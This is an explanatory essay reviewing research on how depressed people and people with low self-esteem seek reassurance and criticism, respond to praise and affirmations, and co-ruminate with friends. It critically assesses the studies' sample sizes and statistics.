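The psychologist Thomas Joiner thought both could be true of the same person. Joiner, Alfano and Metalsky (1993), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, combined Coyne's theory with Swann's finding that people with negative self-views enjoy praise but don't believe it. For the depressed man and his girlfriend, the combined loop would go roughly like this:

1. He feels worthless and wants to feel better, so he asks whether she loves him.
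2. She says yes, and for a moment he feels better.
3. He then compares her answer with what he believes about himself. It doesn't fit, and she may only have been kind, so he has two reasons to doubt it.
4. He looks for an answer he can believe: "You must find me exhausting. Be honest."
5. If she denies it, he has more reassurance that he can't believe. If she agrees, he believes her and it hurts, so he needs comfort again.
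6. No answer satisfies him for long. She tires of the questions and pulls away, which confirms his low opinion of himself.

Coyne's theory covers every step except the fourth. This matters to anyone who lives with a depressed person, because the two theories differ on what the person wants when he asks to hear the worst about himself. In Coyne's theory he hopes for a denial that sounds sincere, whereas in Joiner's part of him wants the other person to agree.

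To test the account, Joiner and his colleagues asked students about their depressive symptoms and how often they sought reassurance and criticism. Five weeks later, they asked each student's roommate what they thought of the student. Depressed students reported seeking more of both. Roommates thought worst of the depressed students who reported seeking a lot of both, as the account predicts. But the students were describing their own behavior, and someone in a low mood may remember asking more often than they did, or judge an ordinary question to have been needy.

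Evraire and Dozois (2011), in *An integrative model of excessive reassurance seeking and negative feedback seeking*, judged that existing models combining the two behaviors lacked empirical support. *Interpersonal Experiences of the Clinically Depressed* (Stefanovich, 2013) found that depression was associated with reassurance seeking but not with negative feedback seeking in a clinical sample of 31 people. That sample is too small to rule out a connection, because a correlation has to reach about .36 to be statistically significant with 31 people, and the correlation between depression and negative feedback seeking in larger bodies of data is closer to .26.

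### Students who scored as depressed

The main evidence for the fourth step comes from experiments that Swann and his colleagues published in 1992. In *Allure of Negative Feedback*, Swann, Wenzlaff, Krull and Pelham gave college students the short form of the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire about symptoms such as sadness and loss of interest. They compared students who scored as depressed or dysphoric (low in mood) with students who did not. The depressed students were more inclined than the others to meet someone who had evaluated them unfavorably.

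Another experiment in the paper tested whether people ask for the feedback they enjoy. Students with negative self-views received either praise or criticism. They reported being pleased by praise and upset by criticism, but when they could choose what to hear next, they asked for unfavorable feedback. This pattern is the best evidence for Joiner's loop, because a person who likes praise but asks for criticism has a reason to alternate between the two.

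However, the three groups of depressed students had only 13, 10 and 6 people. If three people in a group of six choose the critic, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

Jill Hooley and John Richters objected that the students may not have been depressed. A high score on a short questionnaire can reflect a bad week, an illness or a broken relationship, and a clinician might not diagnose depression in someone with such a score. This matters to the theory because clinical depression is more painful than ordinary low mood, so people who have it might be more eager for praise and less willing to give it up for confirmation of their negative self-views.

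Swann, Wenzlaff and Tafarodi replied with two further experiments, also in 1992. One let participants do a different study instead of meeting either evaluator, and depressed participants chose that study over meeting the admirer. Disbelief alone would not obviously make someone avoid an admirer, but fear of disappointing the admirer might.

In the other experiment, mildly depressed people became more interested in their weaknesses after praise. If they had sought negative feedback only because they were gloomy, praise and criticism should have had the same effect. But neither experiment answers Hooley and Richters's objection, because the participants were again people with raised scores on depression questionnaires.

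### People with a diagnosis

Giesler and colleagues answered that objection by using interviews to diagnose depression. They recruited participants from a university's pool of psychology students and through newspaper advertisements, and a trained graduate student conducted standard clinical interviews. The researchers excluded nine people they had recruited as depressed who did not meet the criteria for major depression. That left 28 clinically depressed people, 25 people with low self-esteem who were not depressed, and 20 with high self-esteem. On a scale from 0 to 40, self-esteem averaged 18.8 in the depressed group, 20.4 in the low self-esteem group, and 38.2 in the high self-esteem group. Because the first two groups had about equally low self-esteem, comparing them shows whether depression makes a difference beyond low self-esteem.

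Each participant was told that two graduate students had each written a personality profile based on the participant's questionnaires, and that there was only time to read one. To help them choose, participants read a short summary of each profile. The summaries were the same for everyone. One described someone who seemed well adjusted, self-confident and happy, and the other someone who seemed unhappy, unconfident and uncomfortable around others. After choosing, participants rated from 1 to 11 how accurate each summary was and how much they wanted to read each profile.

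| | High self-esteem | Low self-esteem | Depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the unfavorable profile | 25% | 64% | 82% |
| Accuracy of favorable summary | 9.70 | 6.60 | 5.67 |
| Accuracy of unfavorable summary | 2.45 | 6.48 | 7.89 |
| Wish to read favorable profile | 9.40 | 8.24 | 7.93 |
| Wish to read unfavorable profile | 8.40 | 8.64 | 9.86 |

Twenty-three of the 28 depressed people chose the unfavorable profile. Given the group's size, the true share is probably between about 64% and 92%, so this is a real majority and hard to describe as balance. The difference between the depressed and low self-esteem groups is less certain, because it narrowly missed statistical significance even on a one-tailed test.

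The ratings show a much milder preference than the choices do. Depressed people rated their interest in reading the unfavorable profile about two points higher than their interest in the favorable one, but they still gave the favorable one nearly 8 out of 11. People with high self-esteem gave the unfavorable profile 8.4, so curiosity about oneself seems to account for much of the interest in either profile. Giesler and colleagues could also reject Alloy and Lipman's suggestion that depressed people might be too apathetic to care about feedback. Depressed people wanted feedback about as much as people with high self-esteem did, and more than nondepressed people with low self-esteem.

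Giesler and colleagues also regrouped all participants by questionnaire score alone, to see whether the earlier student studies had been misleading. Of the 41 people with raised scores, 78% chose the unfavorable profile, compared with 38% of the other 32 participants. But those 41 included all 28 diagnosed people, so the comparison largely repeats the main result. The other 13 had raised scores but no diagnosis, and about nine of them chose the unfavorable profile. This suggests that Swann's students would have leaned the same way as patients, but the group is too small to establish this.

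The experiment is less informative about whether depressed people *want* the criticism. Participants tended to choose the summary they rated as more accurate. Among people with low self-esteem, all 11 who found the unfavorable summary more accurate chose it, and eight of the 11 who found the favorable summary more accurate chose that one. Once the researchers controlled for perceived accuracy, depression no longer predicted how much people wanted to read the unfavorable profile. Swann's group interpreted this as support for self-verification, since in their theory people want feedback because it fits their self-views, while Gregg interpreted it as support for his own account.

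Another problem is that one of the summaries said the person seemed unhappy, which is part of the diagnosis. A depressed person who chose that summary was choosing the one that described her mood correctly, whatever she thought of her worth. Giesler and colleagues acknowledged this. To avoid it, the summaries would have had to differ on something that depression doesn't make true, such as whether the person is kind or intelligent. The study also had no comparison group with another disorder, such as anxiety, so the preference may not be specific to depression.

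The researchers also looked at whether depressed people pass up praise that they would believe. Before the choice, participants ranked five attributes, such as intellectual ability and social competence, by how much they wanted feedback on each. In the high self-esteem group, 58% put their best attribute first, compared with 48% of the low self-esteem group and 36% of the depressed group. Depressed people still wanted to hear about their strengths more than their weaknesses, but less consistently than the other groups, which may mean that even deserved praise appealed to them less. Loss of interest in pleasant things is a symptom of depression, so this difference could arise without any motive to confirm a self-view.

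Self-verification theory applies to self-views that people hold firmly, and Giesler and colleagues argue that people can hold a negative self-view firmly even when it comes from depression, which usually passes. They cite studies, not all in agreement, in which self-esteem returned to normal once depression lifted. A depressed woman may be sure in March that she is a failure and sure in September that she isn't. If so, the preference for criticism should come and go with the depression. Giesler and colleagues tested each person only once, but researchers could check this by offering the same people the choice again after they recover.

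### What happens over time

Joiner's loop is a proposed sequence of events, so the most direct evidence comes from studies that follow people for weeks or months. Swann, Wenzlaff, Krull and Pelham asked students in the middle of a semester how much they wanted unfavorable feedback from their roommates. Among students with low mood, those who wanted more of it were more likely to have a roommate who rejected them by the end of the semester. However, the roommate's dislike may have come first and led the student to want an honest explanation for it.

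*The Price of Soliciting and Receiving Negative Feedback* (Joiner, 1995) followed 100 students and their roommates. Students became more depressed if they were interested in criticism and their roommate also had a low opinion of them, but not if only one of these was true. Someone who asks an admiring roommate for criticism will not hear much of it, and someone with a critical roommate may be able to avoid the subject. Later research found a similar pattern with exams: students who sought negative feedback and then did worse on a midterm than their own standard became more depressed, but not more anxious. Seeking negative feedback may therefore make people more vulnerable to depression after setbacks, or a very negative self-view may cause both the interest in criticism and the strong reaction to a bad grade.

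Reassurance seeking has a larger literature than negative feedback seeking. Joiner and Metalsky (2001), in *Excessive Reassurance Seeking*, reported six studies. In one, reassurance seeking distinguished depressed patients from people with other diagnoses, but other interpersonal habits did not. Another study began with people who had no depressive symptoms, and those who later developed symptoms had sought more reassurance at the start. This is better evidence than a correlation at one time because the reassurance seeking came before the depression. Haeffel, Voelz and Joiner (2007) distinguished two possible roles for reassurance seeking. It might determine whether a depressed person loses other people's support, or it might make anyone who does it more likely to become depressed when life gets hard. Coyne's original loop requires only the first role.

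*Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection* (Starr and Davila, 2008), one of two meta-analyses of this research, found an average correlation of .32 between reassurance seeking and depression, from 38 studies with 6,973 participants. Rejection is supposed to drive the loop, but its correlation with reassurance seeking was only .14, from 16 studies. These correlations mean that reassurance seeking shares about 10% of its variation with depression and about 2% with rejection.

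Starr and Davila also found that the correlation between reassurance seeking and rejection was larger when reassurance seekers reported the rejection themselves than when others reported it. Some of the rejection may therefore exist mainly in the depressed person's perception, the assumption Coyne had set out to challenge. But roommates and partners may be reluctant to admit to researchers that they no longer like someone who is ill, just as Coyne thought they were reluctant to admit it to the person.

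The usual reassurance-seeking questionnaire adds to the problem because two of its four questions ask whether close friends and partners get irritated or fed up with being asked for reassurance. Anyone who scores high on it has already reported some rejection, so scores will correlate to some extent with other reports of rejection whether or not the theory is true.

Wakeling, Stukas and colleagues (2020) combined 102 studies in *Negative Feedback Seeking and Excessive Reassurance Seeking Behavior and Depression*. Many more of these studies measured reassurance seeking than negative feedback seeking.

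| | Effects | Correlation with depression | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback seeking | 31 | .26 | .21 to .32 |
| Excessive reassurance seeking | 103 | .33 | .31 to .36 |

Depressed people therefore seek both comfort and criticism somewhat more than others do, which agrees with Joiner. The correlations don't show that the same individuals seek both, since some depressed people might ask mainly for comfort and others mainly for criticism. A correlation of .26 also doesn't mean that depressed people prefer criticism to praise, since they may still prefer praise, but less strongly than others do.

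The severity of people's symptoms did not affect the size of either correlation, which partly answers Hooley and Richters. The correlation between depression and negative feedback seeking was smaller in romantic relationships than in others, which fits the idea that the risk of rejection discourages people from seeking criticism. In children and adolescents, the correlation with negative feedback seeking was larger than in adults, and the correlation with reassurance seeking was smaller.

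Starr and Davila found a stronger connection between reassurance seeking and depression in samples with more women, but Wakeling and colleagues later found no difference between the sexes. The later analysis is probably more reliable because it included far more studies of reassurance seeking.

Few studies have followed these behaviors from day to day. *The bidirectional relationship between depression and perceived social support among college freshmen* reports that, among students followed over a longer period, depression predicted feeling less supported later, and vice versa. For the same paper, 1,016 first-year students also filled in a questionnaire every evening for a week. The long-term result fits the beginning and end of Coyne's loop but doesn't address the middle, because it concerns how supported students felt, not what they had asked anyone for. Some diary research on reassurance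 seeking suggests that it harms relationships only when the person is also insecure about them.

Other habits could produce the same loss of support. Earlier studies cited in *Interpersonal stress generation among young adolescents* found that social withdrawal and reassurance seeking are both followed by fewer good experiences with peers and more bad ones. Those studies had not compared both habits with helpful behavior in the same young people. Fearey, Evans and Schwartz-Mette (2021), in *Emotion Regulation Deficits and Depression-Related Maladaptive Interpersonal Behaviors*, added the habit of turning conversations back to oneself. Another is talking at length with a friend about problems, which psychologists call co-rumination, though this often makes the friendship closer. To test Joiner's loop properly, researchers would have to record requests for comfort, requests for criticism and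 the other person's reactions in the same pairs of people, day by day. No one seems to have done this.

### Choosing sad music

Depressed people who see sadness as part of who they are might hold on to it for the same reason they seek out criticism, which is to confirm their view of themselves. In three studies reported in *Sad as a Matter of Choice?* (Millgram, Joormann and colleagues, 2015), clinically depressed people were more likely than others to do things that would maintain or increase their sadness. They more often chose to look at sad pictures and listen to sad music. After learning to change their feelings about a picture by reinterpreting it, they were also more likely to use the technique to feel worse. A lack of skill at cheering themselves up would not explain this, so the researchers concluded that depressed people may differ from others in what they are trying to feel.

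Yoon and colleagues (2020) proposed a less surprising explanation, that depressed people want to feel better, like everyone else, and slow, quiet music helps. Their depressed participants also preferred sad music, and when asked why, most said that it calmed them. The participants were all female students with an average age of about 20, so the explanation may not hold for depressed people in general.

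Arens and Stangier (2020), in *Sad as a Matter of Evidence*, tested the two explanations against each other in an older sample. They compared 50 patients with major depression at a Frankfurt clinic with 50 people who had never had a mood disorder. Participants heard six 30-second instrumental clips (two sad, two happy and two neutral) and picked one to hear in full. They then rated two possible reasons for their choice: that the clip "made me feel good" and that it "made me feel like myself."

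Among the depressed patients, 51% chose a sad clip and 33% a happy one, compared with 32% and 50% of the other participants. The groups reacted to the clips in much the same way, so the difference wasn't simply that the patients failed to hear the happy clips as happy. Depressed people who chose sad music mostly said it made them feel like themselves, while the others who chose it mostly said it made them feel good. Among those who chose happy music, depressed people gave feeling good as their reason even more clearly than the others did.

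The evidence for the difference in choices is weaker than it sounds. Arens and Stangier reported that the difference was statistically significant (p = .042), but their published percentages give a p-value of about .14. The difference also shrank when they adjusted for how sad and happy people felt on arrival, so depressed people may choose sad music partly because they are sad at the time, as many people do after a breakup. After this adjustment, they reported p = .035 for choosing sad over happy music, but that value matches a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test gives about .07.

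Depressed people's answers about sadness in general are consistent with both explanations. They agreed more than the others that sadness can make them feel like the person they truly are (3.1 against 1.8), but rated its ability to make them feel good, calm or alive about the same as the others did, at 3.3. Each belief had a correlation of .32 with choosing sad music. Despite their preference for sad music, depressed people had little desire to feel sad in daily life, averaging 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 4.1 for happiness.

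The answer "It made me feel like myself" is also ambiguous. Someone who feels low may mean only that the music matched her mood, not that it fit her beliefs about what kind of person she is. The clips also did not separate sadness from calm. The sad ones included Samuel Barber's slow "Adagio for Strings," and the happy ones included Offenbach's "Infernal Galop" (the can-can), which a tired person might avoid for reasons unrelated to her self-view. A fairer test would include calm, happy music and loud, agitated sad music. If depressed people want to feel calm, they should pick the calm, happy piece over the agitated, sad one. If they want to feel like themselves, they should pick sad music whether it is calm or agitated.

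## How people with low self-esteem take reassurance and compliments

In Joiner's loop, reassurance makes a depressed man feel better only briefly, because he doubts it. A 1987 experiment by Swann, Griffin and colleagues supports that step. Praise tended to please people with negative self-views without convincing them.

Hoplock, Stinson and colleagues (2018), in *Self-esteem, epistemic needs, and responses to social feedback*, asked 241 students in romantic relationships to imagine a compliment. Some imagined getting a surprisingly high exam mark and hearing their partner say, "You are really intelligent and hard-working!" Others imagined the same compliment going to a stranger called Jamie. Students with lower self-esteem expected to feel less happy, secure, valuable and accepted after the compliment than other students did. They also scored lower on a set of questions about whether they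 would deserve it, whether it was sincere and whether their partner would say such a thing again.

When the compliment went to Jamie, people with low self-esteem thought Jamie would believe it, just as people with high self-esteem did. This counts against the idea that people with low self-esteem distrust compliments in general because they think partners say nice things out of politeness.

Their doubts were mild, though. By a rough calculation from the published figures, students one standard deviation below average in self-esteem still rated the happiness and acceptance they expected to feel at about 5.5 out of 7. The researchers also predicted that the compliment would make these students feel less secure in their own relationships, but the evidence was weak (p = .076 for the key comparison). A single imagined remark is unlikely to change how someone feels about a partner of two years.

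### Repeating "I am a lovable person"

People can also praise themselves, and self-help books recommend doing so by repeating positive statements. Wood, Perunovic and Lee (2009), in *Positive Self-Statements*, tested whether this works. They first surveyed 249 students, and about half said they used such statements often. According to National Geographic's *The peril of positive thinking*, students with high self-esteem used them most. On average, those with low self-esteem also thought the statements helped, but they were more likely to say that the statements sometimes made them feel worse.

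In the first experiment, 68 students wrote down their thoughts and feelings for four minutes. Half of them also told themselves "I am a lovable person" whenever a doorbell rang, which was every 15 seconds. Students with high self-esteem felt better if they had repeated the statement, and students with low self-esteem felt worse. In their notes, those with high self-esteem mostly agreed with the statement, while those with low self-esteem were as likely to write that they were unlovable as that they were lovable. Students with low self-esteem seem to have felt worse because repeating the statement led them to argue against it.

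In the second experiment, 116 students thought about the same sentence, some considering only how it was true and others how it was both true and not true. Students with low self-esteem felt worse if they had considered only how it was true. Wood and her colleagues suggested that people who are supposed to think only positive thoughts, but keep having negative ones, see this as another failure. A 1991 study by Norbert Schwarz supports that explanation. People asked to remember twelve occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people asked to remember six, apparently because they struggled to think of so many. This could happen to anyone, whether or not they want to confirm a negative self-view.

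Flynn and Bordieri later tried to repeat these findings (*On the failure to replicate past findings regarding positive affirmations and self-esteem*, 2020).

| Experiment | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, first | 68 | Repeating the statement or not | Low self-esteem: felt worse after repeating it |
| Wood and colleagues, second | 116 | Thinking only how it is true, or how it is true and not true | Low self-esteem: felt worse after thinking only how it is true |
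| Flynn and Bordieri, first | About 225 | Positive affirmation or no statement | No difference, whatever people's self-esteem |
| Flynn and Bordieri, second | About 237 | Positive affirmation or writing about one's values | No difference |

The first replication matters more because it kept the original comparison. Wood's first experiment had only 17 students in each group, so the groups had to differ by about 0.7 standard deviations for the difference to be statistically significant. If about half of Flynn and Bordieri's participants had lower self-esteem, the corresponding groups had around 56 people each, which gave them a better than 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. They could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. So the large harm that Wood's experiment implied is probably not real, though a small one might be. The second replication provides little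 evidence about harm because both groups did something meant to help.

Wood's measures of mood were also indirect. In one question, Wood asked students how likely a 30-year-old was to be in a happy, loving romance. Students who had just spent four minutes thinking about whether they were lovable might answer pessimistically without being in a worse mood.

Affirmations may still help some people. PsyPost's *The complex science of positive affirmations and why they occasionally backfire* describes a 2025 study of adults with symptoms of depression but no diagnosis. Those who wrote their own affirmations twice a day reported better self-esteem after 15 days than those who did not. People who write their own affirmations can choose ones they believe, which Wood's students couldn't do. But the people writing affirmations knew the exercise was meant to raise their self-esteem, so they may have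 reported an improvement because they expected one.

The popular claim that affirmations harm the people who need them most rests on two fairly small experiments that other researchers have failed to replicate. It is more plausible that people with low self-esteem argue against affirmations, since this fits much other research on what they find credible.

### Inflated praise for children

Praise can also do harm by raising expectations. Eddie Brummelman, a Dutch psychologist, studied "inflated praise," in which an adult adds a word like "incredibly" or "perfect" to an ordinary compliment. Adults gave about twice as much of it to children they knew to have low self-esteem, according to Health24's *Inflated praise may backfire with kids* (2014). This is natural, since a bigger compliment looks like a way to reassure a child who seems to doubt an ordinary one.

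Brummelman and his co-workers then tested the effect of the word "incredibly." They told some children that they had made a beautiful drawing and others that they had made an "incredibly beautiful" one, then counted how many difficult pictures each child chose to draw next. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that children with low self-esteem chose fewer difficult pictures after the inflated praise, while children with high self-esteem became more willing to try them.

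Both compliments contradict a child's low opinion of her drawing, so a mismatch with her self-view can't be the whole explanation. Disbelief is also a poor explanation, because a child who thought the adult was just being nice would have no reason to avoid the harder pictures. She may instead think the adult now expects something incredible every time, and so pick a picture she can't spoil. The experiment did not test this explanation, but the child's worry would resemble adults' fear of disappointing an admirer.

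A later study by Brummelman and three colleagues followed families over time. Child and Family Blog's *Children's self-esteem decreases when parents' praise increases* summarizes it as a feedback loop, in which children with low self-esteem attract more inflated praise and the praise lowers their self-esteem further. The evidence that the praise lowers self-esteem is weaker than the evidence from the drawing experiment, because the researchers did not decide which parents would inflate their praise. Parents may notice that a child is losing confidence before it shows up on a questionnaire, and praise her more in response.

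Brummelman, Crocker and Bushman (2016), in *The Praise Paradox*, argued that praise of the person, such as "You're smart!", can also backfire. A child who has been told she is smart and then fails a test has some reason to conclude that she isn't. Adults also tend to give this kind of praise to the children it suits least. It is unclear whether adults react the same way to praise inflated with words like "incredibly", since these experiments involved children and a task they could see they had done well or badly.

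### Sympathy or a silver lining

In *You can't always give what you want*, Marigold, Cavallo and colleagues (2014) compared two ways of responding when someone with low self-esteem tells a friend or partner about a setback. One, positive reframing, reassures the person about the event: it wasn't so bad, it will get better, at least you learned something. The other, which they called negative validation, tells the person that their reaction is normal and appropriate. The New York Times' *When Negativity Is What We Need* gives "that really sucks" as an example.

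People with low self-esteem usually preferred the second response. The researchers found no evidence that positive reframing helped them, according to the University of Waterloo's *Not everyone wants cheering up, new study suggests*. Citing the same research, Hoplock and her co-workers report that people with low self-esteem felt worse about the relationship after they shared a failure and the listener expressed confidence in them. Denise Marigold, who led the studies, said that such people feel others don't understand their problems or accept their feelings. Truthdig's *Don't Try to Cheer Me Up, Man* gives the sample as 1,000 people aged 18 to 30, across six scenarios.

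Some supporters also found it frustrating and tiring to help a friend with low self-esteem. Those who tried to cheer the friend up often felt worse about themselves, and were more likely than those who sympathized to think the conversation had gone badly. People with low self-esteem may also hint at what is wrong instead of asking for help. According to a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), they hint because they fear rejection, but hinting frustrates their partners and can lead them to withdraw. Repeated requests for reassurance can also wear partners down.

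Marigold attributes the preference to self-verification, but "that really sucks" is a comment on the event, not on the person's worth. A simpler explanation is that a failed exam looks worse to someone who already thinks she is stupid, so she finds the silver lining less believable than a confident student would. She might also want her friend to take the problem seriously before trying to solve it, which confident people want too. The studies provide good evidence of which reply people with low self-esteem welcome, but much weaker evidence of why they welcome it.

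An AI assistant faces nearly the same choice as these friends when a user tells it "I failed again, I'm useless." In most self-verification experiments, people read strangers' evaluations of them, and nobody was distressed or had asked for help. Marigold and her colleagues studied people with low self-esteem who confide a setback to someone who wants to help, so their work is the closest human evidence on how to answer a distressed user.

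The evidence from friends does not directly match the case of a user talking to a machine. The friends were responding to bad events, but a user may also be stating a global belief about himself, and sympathy about the event can sound like agreement with the belief. The definition of negative validation can blur this distinction because it covers people's actions as well as their feelings. A man who has shouted at his children can be told that his guilt is understandable without being told that the shouting was reasonable. People may also welcome a response in one conversation that does not help them over a month. And a friend's sympathy shows that the friend cares, whereas a user may doubt that a machine does.

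### Compliments that people accept

People with low self-esteem can benefit from some compliments. Marigold, Holmes and Ross (2007), in *More Than Words*, asked people to recall something nice their partner had recently said. People with low self-esteem who were encouraged to describe what the compliment meant and why it was significant felt as good about the compliment, themselves and the relationship as people with high self-esteem did. The effect was still there two weeks later. It held across three studies, which is better support than most findings in this area have, although all three came from the same research group.

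The request may work because it presupposes that the compliment was significant. A person explaining why her partner admired her has skipped the question of whether he meant it. She also supplies the meaning herself, so nobody is pushing a general judgment on her. *Who can't take a compliment?* (Kille, Eibach and colleagues, 2017) likewise linked people's ability to accept praise from those close to them to their self-esteem and to how abstractly they were thinking. Hoplock and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that people with low self-esteem otherwise respond badly to a partner's compliments, and add that partners may begin to "walk on eggshells" around them.

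The subject of the praise also matters. In Hoplock's second experiment, people with low self-esteem who had received good results from a bogus personality test were equally interested in hearing more good news and more bad news. In her third, they could ask for more praise about one of their strengths, and they did so and felt better afterward. Because they chose whether to ask, those who asked may have been in a better state to begin with, but the result agrees with Swann's 1989 studies, in which most participants also preferred to hear about their strengths.

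Wood and her colleagues recommended being specific for a similar reason. They thought "I choose good gifts for people" would work better than "I'm a generous person" because it is harder to dispute. The advice is sensible, but they did not test it. It fits Marigold's 2007 result if the specific remark comes first and the person draws the general conclusion from it, as her participants did.

The case for acknowledging a person's feelings before offering praise depends partly on Marigold's 2014 work and partly on three studies at Ohio State University, in which students thought about something that had made them angry and talked to an experimenter about it. When the experimenter validated their feelings, students returned to their normal mood, but when the experimenter invalidated them, their mood generally kept getting worse (Medical Xpress, 2020). Jennifer Cheavens, one of the researchers,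 argues in Ohio State News' *The power of validation in helping people stay positive* that people who feel understood can then take in feedback about how they might change.

That last step is her interpretation. The students were not selected for low self-esteem, and comparing validation with invalidation can't show whether validation helped or invalidation hurt. A friend who followed all of this advice might say, "You worked on that for weeks, so of course you're miserable. I used your summary of chapter three to revise, and it was the only one I understood." Some evidence supports each part, but none of these researchers compared the combination with either part alone or with the two parts in reverse order.

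## Friends who dwell on problems together

Some pairs of friends discuss the same failed exam day after day, a habit psychologists call co-rumination. Amanda Rose, a psychologist at the University of Missouri, introduced the idea in 2002 and defined it as "excessively discussing personal problems within a dyadic relationship", meaning a relationship between two people. *Problem Talk in Adolescence*, a study of how the habit develops in boys and girls, lists five features: the friends talk about problems at length, go over the same ones repeatedly, speculate about them, encourage each other to keep talking, and dwell on how bad they feel.

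Rose measured co-rumination with a 27-item questionnaire about what two friends do when one of them has a problem. The protocol of a Dutch trial, *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination*, reproduces five of the items. One is "we'll talk about every part of the problem over and over". In others, the friends try to work out every bad thing that might happen, or talk a lot about how bad the one with the problem feels. People rate each item from "not at all true" to "really true".

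Most of these items measure how much the friends talk, which separates co-rumination from ordinary self-disclosure. A girl who tells her friend that her parents are divorcing is self-disclosing, but the two are co-ruminating if they spend every lunch break for a month discussing what might go wrong next. People ruminate alone, and Calmes and Roberts (2008), in *Rumination in Interpersonal Relationships*, found that college students' answers about rumination and co-rumination were distinct enough to treat the two separately.

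Rose gave her questionnaire to 608 children in the third, fifth, seventh and ninth grades, roughly ages 8 to 15. Children who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Girls reported more co-rumination than boys, which helped explain both their closer friendships and their greater distress. Calmes and Roberts suggest that the closeness comes from the disclosure in co-rumination and the distress from the rumination.

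### How a conversation gets bleaker

Suppose Nina tells her friend Leah that some classmates met at the weekend without inviting her. Leah says, "That's horrible. They must have planned it behind your back." The reply is loyal, but Nina had not mentioned a plan. Nina then remembers that the same girls were quiet at lunch on Thursday, and says they have probably been avoiding her for weeks. Leah says they avoid her too, and that "people like us always get left out." Nina says university will be the same, and Leah agrees it probably will.

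In each reply, one girl accepts the other's gloomy interpretation and adds to it. Leah first suggests a motive for the classmates, so Nina's memory of Thursday then looks like evidence for it. Leah's story about herself makes one missed party seem to show what kind of people they are. By the end, both girls believe something worse than either believed at the start, and neither has asked whether the party was planned at all. They probably also feel closer, because each has found someone who sees things as she does.

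Leah could have acknowledged Nina's feeling without agreeing with her belief by saying that she would be hurt too and asking how Nina heard about the party. Such talks usually end when one friend gets bored or has to go home, but a chatbot is available all night.

Researchers videotaped 108 young adolescents talking with a peer about something that had made them angry. Speakers ruminated more when the listener encouraged it more, but the amount of co-rumination did not predict how angry they were afterward. The recordings also do not show whether the listeners' encouragement caused the rumination, because a listener may ask more questions when the speaker is already dwelling on the problem.

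Schwartz-Mette and Rose (2012), in *Co-rumination mediates contagion of internalizing symptoms within youths' friendships*, followed 274 pairs of friends for six months and found that one friend's depressive symptoms tended to spread to the other. Co-rumination statistically accounted for some of this spread, but ordinary self-disclosure did not, which is good evidence that the way friends talk about problems matters.

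The connection with self-verification is less direct. Rose's questionnaire measures how friends talk about problems, and two friends can go over a bully's behavior for hours without either thinking less of herself. Self-verification theory would predict that Nina finds Leah's replies especially convincing if she already thinks of herself as someone people leave out. That is plausible, but research on co-rumination mostly doesn't measure whether friends confirm each other's negative self-views.

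### Closer friends and more depressed friends

In a 2007 study, Rose, Wendy Carlson and Erika Waller followed schoolchildren over a school year. Among girls, co-rumination predicted closer friendships later on, but also more depression and anxiety. Closer friendships and more symptoms in turn predicted more co-rumination, so a girl could become both more distressed and closer to the friend she co-ruminated with. Among boys, co-rumination predicted closer friendships but not more symptoms. The researchers warned that adults might overlook some girls at risk because they seem to have supportive friends.

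Two meta-analyses found small correlations between co-rumination and distress. Spendelow, Simonds and Avery (2017) combined 38 studies with 12,829 participants and found average correlations between .14 and .26 with measures of depression, anxiety and related problems. Dong, Qi and Zhao (2025), in *The Relationship Between Co-rumination and Depressive Symptoms*, combined 66 studies with 27,794 participants and found a correlation of .128 with depressive symptoms (95% confidence interval .106 to .150). At that size, co-rumination and depressive symptoms share less than 2% of their variation. About 54% of people who co-ruminate more than average would have above-average symptoms, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

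The small overall association between co-rumination and depression could hide a larger harm. Dong and colleagues proposed that co-rumination affects people through both distress and the support that a closer friendship provides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that co-rumination has a direct effect of .20 on depression and an effect of .35 on friendship quality, which in turn has an effect of −.20 on depression. The path through friendship then contributes .35 × −.20 = −.07, and the total is .13, close to what Dong and colleagues found. On these numbers, friends who stayed as close without co-ruminating would be less depressed. But a direct effect of .13 with no benefit from friendship would give the same total, so the pooled correlation is not evidence for the two paths.

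Nor do these correlations show which came first. Spendelow and his co-workers used only data collected at one time, and a depressed teenager has more problems to talk about. Studies that follow people for months have given mixed results:

| Participants | What researchers found over time |
|---|---|
| Schoolchildren, one school year (Rose, Carlson and Waller) | Co-rumination predicted more symptoms in girls only; symptoms predicted co-rumination in both sexes |
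| 496 adolescents aged 13 to 16, six months | Co-rumination predicted depression, and depression predicted co-rumination |
| 83 early adolescent girls | Co-rumination went with depression but did not predict changes in it |
| 510 Dutch adolescents, four waves | Co-rumination did not predict later depression or friendship quality |

Starr and Davila's *Clarifying co-rumination* included only 83 girls, too few for its result to count for much against the other studies. In a sample that size, a correlation has to reach about .22 to be statistically significant, and the true effect is probably smaller.

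The Dutch study, *More benefits than costs* (2025), is harder to dismiss because it also compared each adolescent with himself or herself at other times. Earlier studies mostly compared people who co-ruminate a lot with people who don't, and these groups may differ in many other ways, such as temperament or trouble at home. Adolescents who generally co-ruminated more were more depressed and had better friendships, as in other studies. But when an adolescent was co-ruminating more than usual, the friendship was better than usual and depressive symptoms were no higher, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the talk itself causes depression. The link with depression may exist because some people are prone to both, although four questionnaires could easily miss a low mood that lasts an evening or a week.

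An average near zero is also compatible with harm to some people and benefit to others. *Co-Rumination with Peers Predicts Risk for Depression in Offspring of Mothers with Major Depression* describes evidence that co-rumination worsens existing vulnerabilities, for example by strengthening the link between stress and depressive symptoms. In daily life, adolescents who co-ruminate a lot tend to have more depressive symptoms when they seek more support. In *Co-Rumination as a Moderator Between Best-Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress* (van der Mey-Baijens, Vuijk and colleagues, 2025), support from a best friend was associated with more perceived stress among those who co-ruminated most.

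*Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms* reported the opposite for socially anxious adolescents. It followed 526 young adolescents for 16 months and found that social anxiety was less closely linked to depressive symptoms among those who co-ruminated more. A shy boy may be much better off with one friend to talk to at length than with none, even if they talk mostly about what went wrong.

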